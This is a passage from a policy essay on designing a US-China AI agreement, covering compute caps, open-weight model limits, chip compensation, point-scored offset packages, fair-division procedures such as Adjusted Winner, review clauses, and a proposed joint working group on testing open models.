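The parties could instead give each country its own cap. To make the burdens equal, the two caps must be in the same ratio as the planned runs. In the worked example, the caps would be 10²⁶ FLOP for the United States and 10²⁵ FLOP for China, so each laboratory would give up four fifths of its planned compute.

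Setting a higher compute limit for US developers than for Chinese ones would turn a temporary tenfold lead into a legal entitlement, much like the naval ratio that Japan came to resent. It is also hard to defend on safety grounds, because the same training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be legal in San Francisco and illegal in Hangzhou.

Different compliance dates are easier to accept because the difference eventually ends. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Beijing could similarly ask for an open-weight limit to apply to Chinese developers a year later, giving Moonshot time to build up its hosted service.

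Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only 111 days after launching K3. If Chinese developers had an extra year before a rule on publishing weights applied to them, Moonshot could publish three more models at that pace, and nobody could withdraw them. Giving American laboratories an extra year before a compute cap would cause a similar problem. If training compute grew fivefold in that year, they could finish training runs five times as large as today's and keep the models. Later dates are safer for duties such as registering chips, where a delay does less lasting harm.

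### Chips and hosted models as compensation

Chips are a natural compensation for an open-weight limit, because a shortage of chips is one reason Chinese developers publish their models. In the earlier invented example, customers wanted 100 units of a model's output at $1 each, but the developer had chips for only 30. A ban cost it the $20 it gained from publishing. If Washington licensed enough chips for 20 more units, the developer could sell 50 units from a closed service and be as well off as before.

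The developer would still have a reason to break the ban. With chips for 50 units, it could earn $50 from its own service and another $20 by publishing. Publishing stops being worthwhile only once the developer has chips for 80 units. A closed service would then earn $80, and publishing would earn no more, because other hosts would take 40 units and leave the developer with $60 in sales plus the $20. Removing its reason to cheat therefore takes chips for 50 extra units in total, rather than the 20 needed to compensate it.

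American politics may not allow even the smaller amount. AI Frontiers suggests letting the American lead in total compute fall slightly, to eight or nine to one, while selling China only chips that match the performance of Chinese ones. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to stop sales whenever the lead falls below ten to one. If the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, the United States could offer no chips under Moolenaar's rule, while a target of eight to one would let China's stock grow by a quarter, to 12.5 units.

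Washington could use its existing licensing system for the compensation chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials no longer presume they should refuse licenses for chips such as the H200. The rule's text in the Federal Register requires applicants to list remote users from China and several other countries, and requires an independent laboratory to check each shipment. A treaty could use the same records to check who was using the compensation chips.

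Rented computing power would suit Washington better than exported chips, since an American provider could cut it off if China broke the agreement. Beijing would value it less for the same reason. Renting it out would also require an exception to the restrictions Washington tightened in November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new licence requirements for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

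Access to American hosted models is even weaker compensation. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has treated API access to a model as a "release" subject to export controls, although the department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had generally not counted remote use of software as an export. *Sovereign by necessity* describes a company that couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the affected models for everyone. A Chinese negotiator would reasonably give little weight to a benefit that Washington could withdraw so quickly.

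### An offset package

The parties can also pair a rule that mainly burdens the United States with one that mainly burdens China. To find such a pair, each government could divide 100 points among three duties, giving more points to those that would burden it more. The scores here are invented.

| Duties in the agreement | Cost to the United States | Cost to China |
|---|---|---|
| Per-run cap | 60 | 15 |
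| Open-weight limit | 15 | 55 |
| Inspections | 25 | 30 |
| Cap and open-weight limit | 75 | 70 |
| Cap and inspections | 85 | 45 |
| Open-weight limit and inspections | 40 | 85 |
| All three | 100 | 100 |

The cap alone places a burden of 60 points on the United States and 15 on China. The open-weight limit alone places 15 on the United States and 55 on China. Together, the rules place 75 points on the United States and 70 on China, so a negotiator might be able to win agreement to both as a package even if neither would be accepted separately.

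The totals in the last row are equal because each government had 100 points to distribute among the three duties. The scores show how a government ranks the duties, but not how much it would lose overall. If all three would cost the United States $200 billion and China $50 billion, an American point is worth four times as much as a Chinese one. The package that looks balanced in points would then cost the United States $150 billion and China $35 billion. Negotiators can use points to find duties that might offset each other, but they need the measured burdens to check the size of the trade.

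The scores also apply to only one draft. If the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP, neither laboratory in the worked example would have to change its plans, so the cap would offset nothing.

Another difficulty is deciding whose losses to count. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports the companies' fear that American restrictions would drive users to Chinese AI. A shared limit largely addresses that fear because it restricts Chinese models too. But American chipmakers and start-ups would still lose business, and a score of 15 may reflect only the leading laboratories' losses. If Washington counted everyone's losses and gave the open-weight limit 30 points, the cap 50 and inspections 20, it would lose 80 points under the package, compared with China's 70.

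Each government also has a reason to exaggerate its burden. Suppose China's true scores are those in the table, but it reports 10 for the cap, 75 for the open-weight limit and 15 for inspections. The package then seems to burden China by 85 points and the United States by 75. Beijing can ask for chips to make up the 10-point difference, although its true burden is 5 points lower than Washington's. If Washington also exaggerates and reports 80, 5 and 15, the package seems balanced at 85 points each, even though both governments have misreported their burdens.

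The fixed total gives some protection because China could raise one score only by lowering the others, and it halved its score for inspections. The United States could respond by asking for much stricter inspections, which by China's own account would hardly burden it.

### Would either side swap burdens?

In the 1980s Stephen Salter, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, proposed a disarmament method that penalizes such exaggeration. *New Proposal Would Cut Through Arms Asymmetries* (Spencer, 1985) compares it to letting one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece. Each superpower would divide 100 points among its own weapons. Each would then choose which of the other's weapons to destroy, up to the same total for both sides, such as 1 point per round. A government that gave a weapon too few points would risk losing it for less than it was worth.

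No arms negotiation had used the method when Spencer wrote. It could suit cuts to data centres, since a government could list them and give them up a few at a time. But each country would choose to cut the assets that most threatened it, which might not be the ones most useful to terrorists. Equal percentage cuts would also leave the American lead in place.

Economists and computer scientists have studied how to divide unwanted tasks, which they call chores. *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Chores* (2020) distinguishes two standards. A division is equitable if everyone gives their own tasks the same total burden score, and envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's tasks.

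Suppose that only the United States accepts the cap, a burden of 60 points, and only China accepts the open-weight limit, a burden of 55. This is nearly equitable, but both would want to swap because each would bear only 15 points under the other's duty. *Fair and Efficient Allocations of Chores under Bivalued Preferences* (2021) considers a similar case, in which each of two people finds a different chore almost effortless. To keep burdens low, each should take the chore they find easier.

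For AI, that would mean an American promise not to publish weights and a Chinese promise not to train very large models. Both promises would be easy to make because neither country does much of what it would give up, and they would do little for safety. Anyone in a household can wash the dishes, but only American laboratories can cancel American training runs. Asking whether either side would swap duties with the other is a good way to find out who feels badly treated, but a poor way to choose the duties.

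Fair-division methods are more useful for settling details once the parties have chosen the duties on safety grounds. The best known is Adjusted Winner, which Steven Brams and Alan Taylor devised for dividing things that both sides want. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) note in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* that the agreement President Carter brokered between Egypt and Israel was very close to what the method would have predicted.

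Suppose the two governments still disagree about three terms, and each divides 100 points among them according to how much it wants its preferred version of each.

| Disputed term | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the cap, within the range the safety evidence supports | 50 | 20 |
| Transition period for open developers | 20 | 55 |
| Inspection procedures | 30 | 25 |

First, each term goes to the government that gave it more points. The United States gets its way on the cap and on inspections, worth 80 points to it, and China gets the transition period, worth 55. The United States then gives up part of what it won until both are equally satisfied, starting with the term on which the two scores are proportionally closest. That term is inspections, and the share it gives up, x, solves:

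80 − 30x = 55 + 25x

So x is about 0.45, and each side ends up with 66 of its own 100 points. Both get well over half because they care most about different things. The method assumes that the parties can split a term, for example by each writing the procedures for some of the sites.

Adjusted Winner guarantees a fair result only for the scores the parties declare. If China learned the American scores, it could declare 48, 21 and 31, narrowly outbidding the United States on the last two terms. China would then win the transition period and nearly all the inspection procedures. It would get 79 points by its true scores, while the United States would get 51.

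Aziz and colleagues show that an honest party always gets at least half of its own points, even if the other party lies. Still, the two governments should submit their scores at the same time and under seal, though each side's intelligence agencies would presumably try to learn the other's scores.

### Why the balance doesn't last

Better algorithms would upset the balance of a package even if it had been scored honestly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To prevent the same capabilities, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 10²⁵ after two. The largest Chinese run would reach this falling cap about 10 months after the largest American one, compared with 17 months under a fixed cap. If that raised the cap's burden on China from 15 points to 40, the package's total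 burden would be 95 points for China and 75 for the United States.

Chinese chip production will probably change the balance more slowly than a change in American export licences, which could have a larger effect within months. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

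Developers can also change their publishing plans, by choice or because a government requires it. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. If Beijing stopped half of the releases that the treaty would otherwise have prevented, China's burden from the treaty's open-weight limit would be about 27.5 points instead of 55. Its burden from the whole package would be 42.5 points, compared with 75 for the United States.

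If Beijing spread a fresh 100 points over the three duties at that stage, the open-weight limit would get 38 points and the cap would rise from 15 to 21, although nothing about the cap had changed. The package's burden on China would appear to be 59 points instead of 42.5. The parties should therefore fix the value of a point when they sign and keep it for every later review.

The American score could rise as well. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, urges Washington to make safer open models a national priority. If that effort succeeded, a limit on open-weight models would burden the two countries more equally, but only because Americans would have more to lose.

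### What a review clause should contain

Each government should report the facts behind the burdens as well as its own scores. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, countries update their chip registers at least every 90 days. The same interval would be sensible for the rest of the data.

| Duty | What each government reports |
|---|---|
| Per-run cap | The largest completed run, the largest run planned for the next 12 months, and the chips reserved for it |
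| Open-weight limit | Planned releases, test results, customers turned away for lack of chips, and use on other companies' servers |
| Inspections | Changes to the chip register, sites visited, and days of work lost |

Much of this is commercially sensitive. Companies could give it to their own government, which would pass on totals and let the other side's experts check a sample.

The simplest way to do the calculations is for both governments to run the same formula on the same data and compare results. If the results differ by more than an agreed margin, a panel the parties chose in advance could find out why. The treaty should name one responsible office in each country. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly in charge of model evaluation or diplomacy with China about AI risks, and that Beijing has a similar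 problem.

The parties should agree on the formula and work through several examples before they sign, because they could easily endorse "equal burden" while disagreeing about what it means. In *Negotiating Primacy*, Cameron (2025) shows that this happened with "strategic stability" in the talks that led to the START I treaty of 1991. Washington and Moscow both appealed to the term but disagreed about what it required. Cameron argues that the treaty reflected the American version and tipped the nuclear balance against the Soviet Union.

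Renegotiation should depend on changes in the difference between the two burdens, not in their size. Under a fixed cap, both burdens can grow every year while the difference stays the same, so a trigger based on size would reopen talks constantly. In the invented package, the difference starts at 5 points, and the parties might agree to renegotiate if it exceeds 20 points in two consecutive reports. China's new controls on its own developers would have raised it to 32.5 points.

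Requiring two reports guards against reacting to a bad estimate. An AI Frontiers article puts the American lead in compute at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, so it is unclear whether Moolenaar's limit of 10 to 1 would allow chip sales today. The article warns that with annual estimates, one error can distort a whole year's sales. Quarterly estimates would limit that distortion, and the parties could require the whole range of plausible estimates to cross the limit before acting.

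Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years but say the interval may need to be shorter. If the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, they would be 125 times as large by the first conference. A full review every year, with a quarterly check for the trigger, would fit the pace of AI better.

The clause must also specify what happens while the parties renegotiate. The country favoured by the old terms has no reason to hurry if they continue, but if they lapse, the other country can escape them by refusing to agree. Scher and colleagues deal with emergencies by letting the head of a technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the United States or China can veto the change. That would help if a dangerous new training method appeared, but not if one side was content with an outdated balance.

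A better default is to keep the restrictions in force for six months and adjust the compensation automatically. Nobody can recall published weights or undo what a laboratory learned from a large run, but rented compute is easy to increase or cut. If the package now burdens China more, China could receive a set amount of extra computing power for each 10 points of difference. If it now burdens the United States more, China could lose some of that compute, or American sites could have fewer inspections. After six months without agreement, either government could give notice that it was leaving. The cap and the open-weight limit should then end on the same day, so that neither country has to keep its commitments after the other has stopped.

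### Does a test of effects give each side a veto?

Critics can object that a test based on effects lets either government block any rule it dislikes, since almost every rule has some unequal effect. They can also argue that the test rewards weakness, because a country with few chips gets compensation or lighter duties and so has less reason to acquire more.

The second complaint is partly justified. Beijing has held up imports of licensed H200 chips, so a treaty that compensated China for its chip shortage would partly reward Beijing's own choice. American laboratories could also exploit the test by announcing huge training runs they never expected to carry out. The parties can limit both problems by compensating only for shortages that the other government causes, and by counting a planned run only if the developer has reserved the chips for it.

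The complaint about vetoes is weaker, since either government can already refuse to sign a treaty for any reason. Under a test of effects, a government at least has to explain its refusal in figures that the other side can check. *The Lost Art*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, argues that nuclear rivals won't negotiate seriously unless arms control serves their interests. The same is probably true of AI. START II showed that a country that considers a treaty's terms unequal may delay it for years and then give it up easily.

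Agreements with unequal burdens can last. If Cameron is right, START I favoured the United States, yet Moscow signed it and it remained in force until it expired in 2009. However, the Soviet Union signed in 1991 from a desperate position that China does not share today. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including national advantage. A government may therefore accept the heavier burden if it gets something else it wants, such as protection from a danger it takes seriously.

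Negotiators can also reduce the risk of obstruction by limiting the remedies that follow a finding of unequal effect. The affected country should be entitled to an offer of compensation within a fixed time, but it should not be allowed to suspend its duties in the meantime.

### A working group on open-weight standards

This work can begin without a treaty. In The Wire China, Loke and Casper propose a joint working group of policy and technical experts, advised by leading developers in both countries. The group would meet regularly to share concerns and good practice before attempting common standards. Neither country would have to give up chips or cancel releases to take part.

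Open models are a practical place to start because both governments can download and test the same weights. They have begun doing so separately. NIST has tested Chinese models, and Loke and Casper report that a Chinese government-affiliated think tank evaluated 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. On 23 July 2026, both countries and 19 other Asia-Pacific economies signed a statement supporting open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). The phrase commits the signatories to little, but a working group could define it in technical terms.

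Even Scher and colleagues, who want a far stricter treaty, list working with China on standards for open models as a step governments could take today, particularly to address biological weapons and similar dangers.

The group's agenda could be uneven if it covered only open models, because the strongest open models are Chinese. Beijing might then suspect that the group was preparing restrictions on Chinese companies. Washington could address this concern by adding to the agenda the methods for testing closed models that Bessent has already said the governments will exchange.

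As a first exercise, each country's experts could test one Chinese and one American open model for the same cyber and biological dangers, first with the developers' safeguards and then without them. They would exchange results only after both had finished. If they disagreed about which models were dangerous, they would learn this without either country making a concession, and they would have to resolve it before anyone could set a shared threshold.
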